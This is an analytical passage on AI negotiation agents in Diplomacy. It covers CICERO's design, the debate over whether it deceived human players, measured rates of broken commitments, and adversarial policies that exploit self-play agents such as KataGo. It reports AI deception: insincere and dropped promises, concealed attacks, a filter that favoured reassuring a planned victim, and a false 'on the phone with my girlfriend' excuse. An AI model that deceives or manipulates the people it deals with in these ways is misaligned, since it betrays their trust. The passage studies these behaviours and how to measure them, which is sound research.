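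The share of contracts an agent keeps can make it look more honest than it is. An agent with one full-order contract on each of 100 turns can break the one that decides the game and still have kept 99 percent. The Learned Deviator won more than half of the few games in which it cheated, but the betrayals don't explain all of that success. It cheated when the potential gain was large and the risk was small, and it was probably already winning many of those games. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game.

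### Honesty that depends on punishment

The Learned Deviator kept its agreements because the researchers tuned it to win against agents that punished cheating. Against agents that never responded to cheating, frequent cheaters had won two to three times as many games as honest agents. Whether an agent trained to win learns to keep agreements therefore probably depends on whether its partners punish cheating. In self-play, where the partners are copies of the agent, it would also have to learn to punish cheating.

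Punishing cheaters may be hard to sustain. Kramár and colleagues also tested whether sanctioning agents would gain by cheating or by no longer punishing, and found that a population of them was close to an equilibrium but not at one. When many agents cheat, punishing them hurts an agent's own results, so each agent has a reason to leave it to others. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that cooperation could gradually erode, and suggest having the same agents play repeatedly or giving them reputations.

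*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes a related problem in a simplified variant of the game, where players can agree to disband their armies. If they disarm before the final year, one player might rebuild its army and seize the others' undefended centres. The agreement holds only if the others can coordinate to punish that player, whereas the sanctioning agents each acted alone.

In these experiments, honesty means only that an agent's next moves fit its contract. A program can check this, so the researchers could count broken agreements exactly, which nobody had done for the feigned interest shown by Facebook's agents. But the contracts cover one turn and contain no claims about what anyone wants. An agent could keep all of them while preparing an attack for the next turn. The measure also doesn't distinguish a simple deviator, which never considers its contract, from a conditional deviator,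 which breaks the contract because it expects its partner to keep it.

Agents can also keep a contract that is unfair. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models wrote their own contracts, and in one setting the models that applied deadline pressure secured 1.3 points more on average than they gave. The DeepMind agents all used the same bargaining solution, so they avoided the disagreements over fairness that Stastny and colleagues had studied. They also never had to agree on what a sentence meant, as people had to with CICERO's promises.

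*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tried to check promises that language models made in ordinary words. It used one model to pick out the promises in a player's messages and another to compare them with the player's next orders. The players most often broke promises to support someone or to join an attack. These counts depend on the judgement of both models, whereas formal contracts can be checked without them.

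An agent can also refuse to cooperate without lying about it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested language models in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a group. A Grok model cooperated 16 percent of the time but deceived others in 0.9 percent of cases. A Qwen model never cooperated in the basic game and broke 13.3 percent of its 143 explicit promises.

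It's uncertain whether punishment would keep such models honest. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used language models to repeat a contribution experiment in which the option to punish had raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. The option slightly lowered the models' contributions, and they showed almost no tendency to retaliate from one round to the next. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models pay to punish or reward one another, and those trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation. DeepMind's sanctioning agents, by contrast, retaliated reliably because their designers had given them a rule for it.

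## How CICERO was built and how it played, 2022

CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy. It made its agreements in private conversations, in ordinary English, with people who didn't know they were talking to a program. DeepMind's agents had instead made formal agreements that a program could check.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system with two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. The researchers had 125,261 human games from webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in total. They used self-play only to train parts of the planner.

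### One turn, step by step

During each negotiation period, CICERO repeats the following steps:

1. An imitation model reads the board, the recent moves and CICERO's conversations, and predicts every player's orders.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions with piKL, the anchored search from the silent version of the game. Orders that would benefit the player giving them become more likely.
3. CICERO picks the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions.
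4. It forms an intent, which consists of its own planned orders and the orders it hopes the recipient will give.
5. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
6. Filters discard some of the candidates, and CICERO sends one that remains.
7. After each message it sends or receives, CICERO plans again. When time runs out, it plays its latest orders.

In one of the paper's examples, CICERO plays France and asks England to stop fighting. If England agrees, CICERO estimates an 85 percent chance that England will retreat, withdraws its fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. In a third version, England offers to leave the Channel if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving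 them would leave it too exposed.

The imitation model in step 1 would be easy to exploit by itself. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model assigns a 94 percent probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England never agreed, and the model's probability for Belgium rises to 85 percent. In human games, players usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one. The planner removes this weakness by checking whether the move would be good for England.

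Because conversations are private, the planner runs a separate search for each of the other six players, using only the messages that player has exchanged with CICERO. It then combines the results and chooses the orders a that maximise

u(a) + β log τ(a),

where u(a) is CICERO's expected score and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives those orders after reading the conversations. With β at 0.003, orders that are a tenth as likely as the alternative need to raise the expected score by only 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points. A promise makes the promised orders more likely under τ, but this has little influence on CICERO's final choice. When predicting other players, the planner uses β values of up to 0.3 before some adjustments, so their messages affect its predictions more than its own messages affect its moves.

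For the recipient's half of the intent, CICERO picks the orders that would help it most from those that the recipient is reasonably likely to give and that people would plausibly discuss at that point. The language model therefore doesn't have to work out which proposal is best, or even which moves are legal.

### Labelling what people meant

To train the language model to follow intents, the researchers needed an intent for each human message. They defined a message's intent as the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped after that message.

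Players' actual orders would have been poor labels, because some players lied and others changed their minds later in the turn. Suppose England promises to support a French move into Holland and then attacks France. If the promise were labeled with the attack, the language model would learn to write friendly promises when it planned to attack.

The researchers instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. They first removed the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, using a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". When labelling a message, they hid all later messages and added a line from each player claiming to have entered the agreed orders. The second model then predicted what the players would do if they kept to what they had said so far.

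On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predicted orders included the right ones 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler model. In the example, England's promise should be labelled with the promised support, even though England then attacked. The language model can thus learn to use a sentence honestly even if the player who wrote it was lying.

Two Diplomacy experts judged messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations. They judged that 93 percent of the messages written with intents fitted the agent's plan, compared with 83 percent for a version that saw the board but no intents and 76 percent for one that saw only the conversation. They rated 37, 29 and 21 percent of the messages, respectively, as high quality. The experts had co-written the paper and had chosen the situations because they were interesting, but they didn't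 know which version wrote each message.

An intent covers only the moves of the two players talking, so matching messages to intents does not check the reasons given for a move or claims about a third player's plans.

### What self-play changed

Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train two networks, one that proposes moves and one that estimates each player's final score from a position. All players in the training games used the same networks, and none sent messages. Brown and colleagues state that they did not attempt reinforcement learning that included conversation.

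This creates a problem, because real players coordinate in private. Germany might agree to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich, and France then moves to the same one. If the two choices are equally common and a model predicts each player separately, it will expect a mismatch half the time. The researchers therefore used an anchor that gives probabilities to combinations of all seven players' orders. Training moved the agent toward

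π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / β ),

where a is now a combination of everyone's orders, τ(a) is its probability in human games on that position, and Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from its own part. They kept the anchor fixed throughout and set β to 0.03. Combinations that people reach by talking stay likely under this formula, so the networks can learn how coordination affects a position without seeing any of the talk that produced it.

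In tests against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, a planner averaged 55 percent with the new score estimates and 47 percent with estimates trained by the earlier Diplodocus method. The earlier method did better among agents that chose their moves independently, 26 to 22 percent, so the new training helped only when the other players coordinated.

| Part of CICERO | What it learned from | Rewarded for the game's result? |
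|---|---|---|
| Score estimates and move proposals | Self-play with a fixed human anchor | Yes |
| Move predictions that use messages | Human games | No |
| Language model | Human messages labelled with intents | No |
| Nonsense filters | Human messages and corrupted or machine-written ones | No |
| Decision to send a message | Human games, plus hand-written rules | No |

The supplement's full list of models confirms this division. The researchers trained the language model with the ordinary imitation loss and did not update it with the results of games. Its input included a rating for the player it was imitating, which they set to the highest level during play to get messages like those of better players. They also put expert-written messages in its input at the start of a game, which improved the style of its opening messages.

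Self-play still influenced what CICERO said, because the planner used the self-play networks to choose intents and one of the filters used their score estimates to discard messages. But when a message led to a good deal, CICERO didn't become more likely to write it again. Its wording therefore could not drift as Facebook's 2017 agents' had, and training could not reinforce a bluff that worked. The language model could still copy bluffs from the human games.

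Self-play training made CICERO considerably stronger. When the researchers replaced the score estimates with ones learned only from human games, CICERO's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0 to 25.8 percent. Against six copies of the full CICERO, the weakened version scored 8.2 percent, well below an even share of 14.3 percent.

### What the filters removed

The language model produced many bad messages even when it was given intents. To catch nonsense, the researchers trained 16 classifiers to distinguish human messages from flawed ones. They made some of the flawed messages by swapping place names, and others by having a weak model fill in missing words without seeing the board. Together the classifiers blocked 53 percent of candidate messages in CICERO's games with people. In a test on 362 messages, they caught 83 percent of the nonsensical ones.

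A second filter screened for messages that contradicted CICERO's plan. An imitation model estimated the probability of CICERO's planned orders with and without the new message. If the message lowered the probability by more than a small threshold, the filter blocked it. In a test with only 20 contradictions, the filter caught 65 percent of them and also blocked 24 percent of the other messages. In live games it removed about 19 percent of candidate messages.

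Because CICERO based its messages on honest intents, a message to a player it planned to attack could reveal the attack. To reduce this risk, the filter for strategic value compared eight candidate messages. For each one, the planner predicted how the recipient would respond and calculated CICERO's expected score if it still played its planned orders. When the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discarded the three lowest-scoring messages and chose at random from the other five.

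The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15 percent of the time. At that rate it discards roughly 6 percent of the candidates it scores, so its influence on the wording is fairly light. In 62 percent of the comparisons where experts had a preference, they chose the message that the filter had kept.

An honest warning of an attack can pass the filter for contradictions but fail this one, because the victim would use the warning to defend. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, wrote on the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that CICERO might withhold details of its plans from a player it had decided to attack. The program could therefore conceal an attack without stating a false plan, which matters for the later charges of deception.

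Simpler rules removed offensive language, exact repeats and strings of very short messages. The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model tended to invent facts about a life outside the game. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, these rules blocked about 15 percent, mostly for being too short.

### Forty games against people

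CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after the in-game year 1908, with scores based on the square of each player's number of supply centres, as in many of the silent games.

CICERO averaged 25.8 percent and its opponents averaged 12.4 percent. This comparison slightly overstates CICERO's advantage, because the scores in each game add up to 100 percent, so every point CICERO won also lowered its opponents' average. CICERO's score was 1.8 times an even share of 14.3 percent.

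CICERO ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over 11 games. It came tenth in the full list of 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The field included both new and experienced players, so these results show that CICERO was well above the average of a mixed group, but not that it could beat the best players.

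During the study, the researchers did not tell players that one of their opponents, CICERO, was a machine, although the website informs users that it takes part in AI research. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier experiments with silent Diplomacy, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the study, the researchers told all the players and asked for permission to publish conversations.

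No in-game message suggested that anyone had recognised CICERO as a program. One player said after a game that one of its accounts might be a bot, but other players in the league did not take up the suspicion.

### How much the conversation helped

SearchBot had scored 26.6 percent against people in the silent game two years earlier. This shows that an agent can get such a score through planning alone, but not that SearchBot was as good as CICERO, because the opponents and conditions were different. The researchers never tested a silent CICERO with people. Emily Dinan, another member of the team, explained on Reddit that people would probably have refused to cooperate with it and quickly identified it as a program.

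The researchers calculated what CICERO would have ordered at the start of each turn, before any messages, and what the silent agent Diplodocus-High would have ordered in the same positions. The table gives averages per game. Support counts as coordinated if the other unit makes the move being supported, and as effective if it changes the outcome.

| Orders | Effective support | Coordinated support for moves |
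|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| CICERO before the turn's messages | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking brought CICERO's orders closer to those of its partners, though people coordinated more with one another. This doesn't show how many points the conversation was worth. The other players had also chosen their moves after talking to CICERO, so orders calculated without those messages were bound to fit them less well. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), claimed that people often preferred CICERO to other human players as a partner, but the lower coordination figures give that claim little support.

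Games between programs were a poor way to measure the value of dialogue. Against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32.0 percent, and a silent version scored 13.7 percent. But removing the intents or the nonsense filters slightly raised the score, apparently because more messages got through. Making CICERO send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4 percent. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so the agents cooperated with any player that sent enough messages.

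If the researchers had rewarded the language model for beating these agents, it would probably have learned to flood them with messages, much as the 2017 agents learned to repeat demands. Copies of CICERO were much harder to influence this way. Against six of them, the more talkative version scored 15.7 percent, within the margin of error of an even share.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, with three players able to send messages and four silent. The most effective kind of communication, sending only messages about moves, was worth 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect could be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Because copies of CICERO respond so little to extra talk, this is weak evidence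 about how its messages affect people.

The same researchers ran about two dozen games with people, and CICERO won nearly all of them. This time the players could reliably tell which opponent was the program. They had been asked to judge whether each opponent was one, but players in the 2022 league had no particular reason to look for a program.

### Five minutes at a time

The short turns may have helped CICERO pass as human. It sometimes contradicted itself. In one test game, playing Austria, it suggested that Italy move to Venice, then told Italy it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy pointed out that the move had been Austria's idea. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that such mistakes raised little suspicion because people were in a hurry and made similar mistakes themselves.

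The team had planned to use games with 24-hour turns, but each game can last for months, so they could not have collected enough of them. Players in these slower games write longer messages and have time to question an odd one. CICERO's models could also process only the last few turns of conversation, so an opponent with time to look back might have noticed that it had forgotten an old agreement.

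A more basic limit is that the planner valued a message only for its effect on the current turn's moves. It did not calculate how making or breaking a promise would affect a player's trust later in the game. Its score estimates came from positions and recent moves, so an attack on a player was scored the same whether or not CICERO had promised to leave that player alone. DeepMind's experiments had shown that keeping agreements is advantageous when partners punish betrayal, but CICERO's planner had no direct way to take this into account.

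Intents also restricted what CICERO could do deliberately with language. It could plan to propose a joint attack, because an attack is a set of orders. But it could not plan a question to reveal an opponent's intentions, or decide when to share a secret or explain a past move. The language model still wrote such messages because it was trained on messages between people.

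## Was CICERO honest? The dispute since 2022

Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest. Within a year, Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). The two groups disagreed partly because dishonesty can mean at least four things in Diplomacy.

Suppose France tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel. If France already plans to move there, this is an insincere promise. If France means it but later gets a better offer from Germany and moves in without telling England, it is a dropped promise. France could also say only true things to England while keeping quiet about a planned attack, which is concealment. Or it could make a false statement, such as that Germany had asked for help when it hadn't.

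If France promises England to stay out of the Channel and then moves a fleet there, England cannot tell whether the promise was insincere or France changed its plans later. The difference lies in what France intended when it wrote the message. Researchers would have to ask a human player what they were planning, but they can record the intent that CICERO attached to each message.

### What Meta claimed

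Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They said that basing each message on CICERO's planned orders maximised its honesty, but acknowledged that some messages contradicted its plans.

This method guards against insincere promises, but CICERO could still break a sincere one because it kept replanning after making it. The method also covers only the current turn. Intents included some orders for later turns, but Brown and colleagues explain that, to save computing time, these came from a model of human players, so when CICERO promised to keep the peace next year, its planner had not computed whether it would.

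The researchers deliberately allowed CICERO to conceal its plans, and this was one purpose of the filter for strategic value. Brown and colleagues compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock.

Mike Lewis, who had also worked on Facebook's 2017 bargaining agents, made a stronger claim. Park and colleagues quote him as saying that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". Given the word "intentionally", his statement could be true even if CICERO broke a promise and attacked an ally, because it might have planned to keep the promise and then found a better move.

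### The charges, game by game

In a 2024 survey in the journal Patterns, Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own.

Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception and argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it made the offer to England only after planning the attack with Germany.

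If they are right, this was an insincere promise, which the intents were supposed to prevent. The order of the messages is strong evidence, but it doesn't show the plan behind each one. According to Brown and colleagues, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player independently, so the one writing to England may have been using a different plan from the one writing to Germany. The promise was also conditional, and an intent is a list of orders that can't include conditions. The language model may have filled in the rest of the promise from what people usually say to a neighbour.

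However, CICERO's filter for strategic value did favour misleading England. If CICERO planned to attack, the filter would score a message that led England to leave the North Sea open higher than one that put England on guard. The filter only removed weak candidate messages, so it could make the conversation more reassuring but could not plan a fake alliance.

The recorded intents would help settle the question. If CICERO's plan already included the attack when it wrote to England, the promise was insincere. If the plan was to defend England, CICERO either dropped the promise later or was running two inconsistent plans at once. England was misled in every case, which meets a behavioural definition of deception. Calling the deception premeditated is a further claim about CICERO's plan, which the transcript alone doesn't prove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, nonetheless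 repeats the charge of premeditated deception as fact.

Two other examples look more like dropped promises. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Both agreements extended beyond a single turn, so CICERO's planner had probably never committed to them. Replanning explains the reversals well, but it doesn't excuse CICERO for letting its partners keep relying on the agreements.

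When Russia asked why CICERO had attacked, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. This may have been false, because Bakhtin and colleagues had no way to make CICERO's explanations match its actual reasons, or it may have been true by luck. The planner predicted Russia's moves, so a record of those predictions would show whether it had expected an attack.

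The last example is the clearest. CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, which was plainly false. Emily Dinan, a Meta researcher, made the exchange public. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

CICERO was probably imitating its training data, in which Brown and colleagues report that people often mention their personal lives. The list of blocked phrases evidently didn't catch this invention. The lie wasn't part of any plan. However, the researchers had already let people assume that CICERO was a person.

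Park and colleagues also overstate CICERO's honesty training when they write that Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of the human games. Meta used that subset only for the model that labelled intents, so the language model's training data still contained many lies.

The examples show that CICERO misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues say that it "systematically" betrayed its allies, but they don't report how many promises it made or how many it kept. A few striking exchanges among thousands of messages could come from a player much more or much less honest than the average person.

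### Counting broken promises

*Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, a forum summary of Meta's announcement, describes CICERO as apparently more honest than most human players. It also reports that Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion on Meta's team, suggested CICERO had become more honest over time, as strong human players do. CICERO's language model didn't learn from winning or losing, so Goff was presumably comparing successive versions built by the researchers.

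Wongkamjan and colleagues later collected data that allow a comparison. In each of their 24 games, two to four people played and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The human players knew in advance they would face a machine. They entered their planned orders before each round of talks, marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked each message they received as true or a lie.

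CICERO couldn't label its own lies, so the researchers also trained a program to extract the moves mentioned in each message. It counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and then didn't order it. It counted successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
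|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

CICERO broke commitments less often than people did. The program that counted the broken commitments was not very accurate. In a test, experts found lies in only about half of the messages it flagged, and it missed about 3 in 10 of the lies they found. But if its false alarm rate, about 0.4 percent of honest messages, was the same for CICERO and for people, removing the false alarms would widen the gap.

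The bigger limitation is that the program only compared promised moves with actual moves, which is where CICERO's design should help it most. It could not detect false offers of friendship or hidden plans, and it did not distinguish promises that were insincere when made from those CICERO later dropped. It would probably have missed the North Sea deception. The low rate is good evidence that CICERO usually made the moves it promised, but it doesn't refute the charge that CICERO sometimes built false alliances.

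The players nonetheless marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. These marks were nearly useless as a measure of honesty. Experts who reviewed a sample of received messages agreed with only 5 of the 289 that players had marked as lies, and found 7 lies that the players had missed.

People also admitted to lying to CICERO more than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues put the rates at 3.7 and 0.6 percent, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent. A fairer comparison divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient, because people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to other people. This gives rates of about 5.3 and 2.0 percent, so the rate for CICERO is less than three times the rate for people, instead of six times. The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO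 because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

This may also help explain why CICERO was less persuasive. People who think they are talking to a program may ignore a suggestion they would accept from a person. The measure also doesn't show whether the message caused the change of plan, since a player might have switched to the same move anyway.

It is less clear how well the players recognised CICERO. The researchers rated their guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of targets that were found. The average rose from 0.58 out of 1 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, or 0.77 for people facing CICERO for the first time. But CICERO held about four of the other six seats in a typical game, so if the score measures how well people found the machines, a player who called every opponent a machine would have scored about 0.8. The rise during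 the game is better evidence than the final score that people learned to recognise CICERO. In a survey, only 29 percent agreed that they could identify all the machines.

### Spotting an offer that invites betrayal

In 2025 the same group tried to detect deceptive offers before the players submitted their orders. The method in *Should I Trust You?* extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses CICERO's own score estimates to calculate what each side would gain or lose. It looks for offers that seem attractive to the listener but would hurt the listener badly, and benefit the speaker, if the speaker made different moves.

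The method was usually right when it flagged an offer, but it missed most deceptive offers. Some misses are expected because it measures the temptation to betray someone, and a player can lie for small gains or about something other than moves. It may also flag an honest player's offer that would be profitable to break.

Language models that play the full game present a similar problem. *Democratizing Diplomacy* compared their promises with their next orders, which shows whether a model kept a promise but not what it was planning when it made the promise. Researchers could ask each model to state its planned orders privately before writing a message, as Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to do. They could then at least separate promises that contradicted the stated plan from promises that the model dropped later.

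### What self-play contributed

CICERO learned its wording by imitation, so self-play isn't needed to explain the story about the girlfriend. Self-play probably did contribute to the broken agreements with England and Russia, because it trained the score estimates that favored an attack when CICERO replanned.

These estimates didn't account for promises, but neither did the alternative estimates that Meta trained only on human games. Self-play therefore can't be the only reason the planner didn't account for the consequences of breaking a promise.

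Self-play could have made betrayal either more or less likely. Human players sometimes take revenge, so estimates learned from their games may rate an attack on a neighbour lower. Self-play with a human anchor keeps some of this behaviour, but it also moves the copies toward whatever improves their own scores, which revenge often doesn't. On the other hand, Brown and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results from human games, so estimates learned from them are noisy, and a planner using those estimates might switch plans more often and so break more promises.

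Brown and colleagues had already built most of the tools to test this, but when they swapped the two sets of estimates, they reported only the effect on CICERO's score. Researchers could measure honesty by repeating the comparison with the same language model, filters and replanning, and recording the intent behind each message. A promise would be insincere if the intent contradicted the message, and dropped if the intent matched the message but not the final orders.

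They would also have to replace the self-play network that proposes moves and adjust the weight the planner gives to orders that fit the conversation. If the new estimates showed smaller differences between moves and the weight stayed the same, CICERO would keep its promises more often simply because the weight had more influence on its choice of move.

Testing this with people would be slow because broken commitments are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.76 to 1 percent of messages, researchers would need about 24,000 messages from each version, more than three times as many as CICERO sent to people in the 24 games. It would be faster to stop recorded games just after CICERO makes a promise, give both versions the same board and conversation, and count how often each abandons the promised move. Running the same positions with the strategic filter switched off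 would show whether self-play also affected what CICERO told the players it was about to attack.

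## Opponents trained to beat self-play agents, 2020 to today

The 82 people who played CICERO in 2022 faced it about three times on average, so they had little chance to study its weaknesses. A program can play one agent millions of times and train only to beat it. To test an agent this way, researchers freeze it, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent gains. They call the frozen agent the victim.

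Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. Suppose T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the attacker does a and the victim does b. The victim always follows the same policy, π(b | s), so the attacker faces

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for the attacker's best policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain that nobody can compute the exact worst case in a large game, because that means going through the whole game tree. A trained attacker therefore gives only a lower limit on exploitability.

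Cross-play tests an agent against a stranger that plays its normal game, so any loss comes from mismatched habits. An exploiter, by contrast, has learned the victim's habits and uses them. In the ten-point game, an agent that always demands 7 gets nothing from a stranger who also demands 7, but no exploiter can get more than 3 points from it. An agent that always demands 1 can reach a deal with almost anyone, but an exploiter will take the other 9 points.

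### Exploiting Diplomacy agents

Anthony and colleagues measured exploitability in no-press Diplomacy by reusing the search from their training method. On each turn, their exploiter sampled the six victims' orders from the victims' policy and searched for the best orders against them. It looked only one turn ahead and needed no training of its own.

The strongest version took candidate moves from both the victim and a human imitation model, and used the victim's estimates of who was winning. A "few-shot" version took moves only from the imitation model and estimates from a separate training run, so its only information about the victim came from a few sampled orders. The researchers included the few-shot version because people had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs within a few games.

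The table shows each exploiter's margin, in percentage points, with one and with four samples of the victims' orders per turn.

| How the victim trained | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Strongest, 1 sample | Strongest, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to its latest version | 1 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Imitating the average of past responses | 11 | 26 | 18 | 36 |
| Responding to a mix of earlier versions | 2 | 14 | 22 | 41 |

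These figures appear to be margins over an even share of 14.3 percent, because some related figures are negative. If so, the strongest exploiters won 48 to 55 percent of games (the paper's main text gives 48 percent). At an equilibrium in which all seven players use the same policy, a single player who switches to another policy can't win more than an even share, so these agents were far from such an equilibrium.

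As training went on, few-shot exploits became less effective but the strongest exploit changed little, so self-play had removed mainly the weaknesses that could be found quickly. The agents were also easier to exploit when they nearly always played their most probable orders, because orders are simultaneous and an opponent that can predict them has a large advantage. For two of the three training methods, giving the exploited agent one more search step before each move reduced the strongest exploiter's margin by about 15 points.

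Self-play has no theoretical guarantees in a seven-player game, so these results don't contradict the theory. The two-player version, France against Austria, is a fairer test. Bakhtin and colleagues trained exploiters for it in two ways. One treated the victim as a black box, and the other took the victim's own networks and trained them further, to beat the victim rather than to find an equilibrium. DORA usually lost to an exploiter, although it had beaten leading human players.

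### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to attack simulated robots in two-player zero-sum games. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of themselves, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as long.

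In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. A blocker trained to beat the runner won 86 percent of the time. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blind runner beat the attacker 99 percent of the time, but it lost to a normal blocker 78 percent of the time, up from 47 percent. The attacker had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

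Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of these games, so strange behavior alone didn't defeat the runner. The attack didn't always work in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the game. The attackers knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle its attacker. Against the other two victims, the attackers did worse than normal opponents did.

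Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner. The new attacker tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first attacker had.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially good at their games, so more skilled agents might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of their opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

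Training their first attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's own training took. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

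This attacker won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, when a single move can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. But human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it had learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

People could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, once after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The expert also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, at 100,000 visits. The attacking program won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, so the expert had apparently understood the weakness in a more general form. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues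 knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After further training, though, the attacker won 47 percent of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

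| Victim | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
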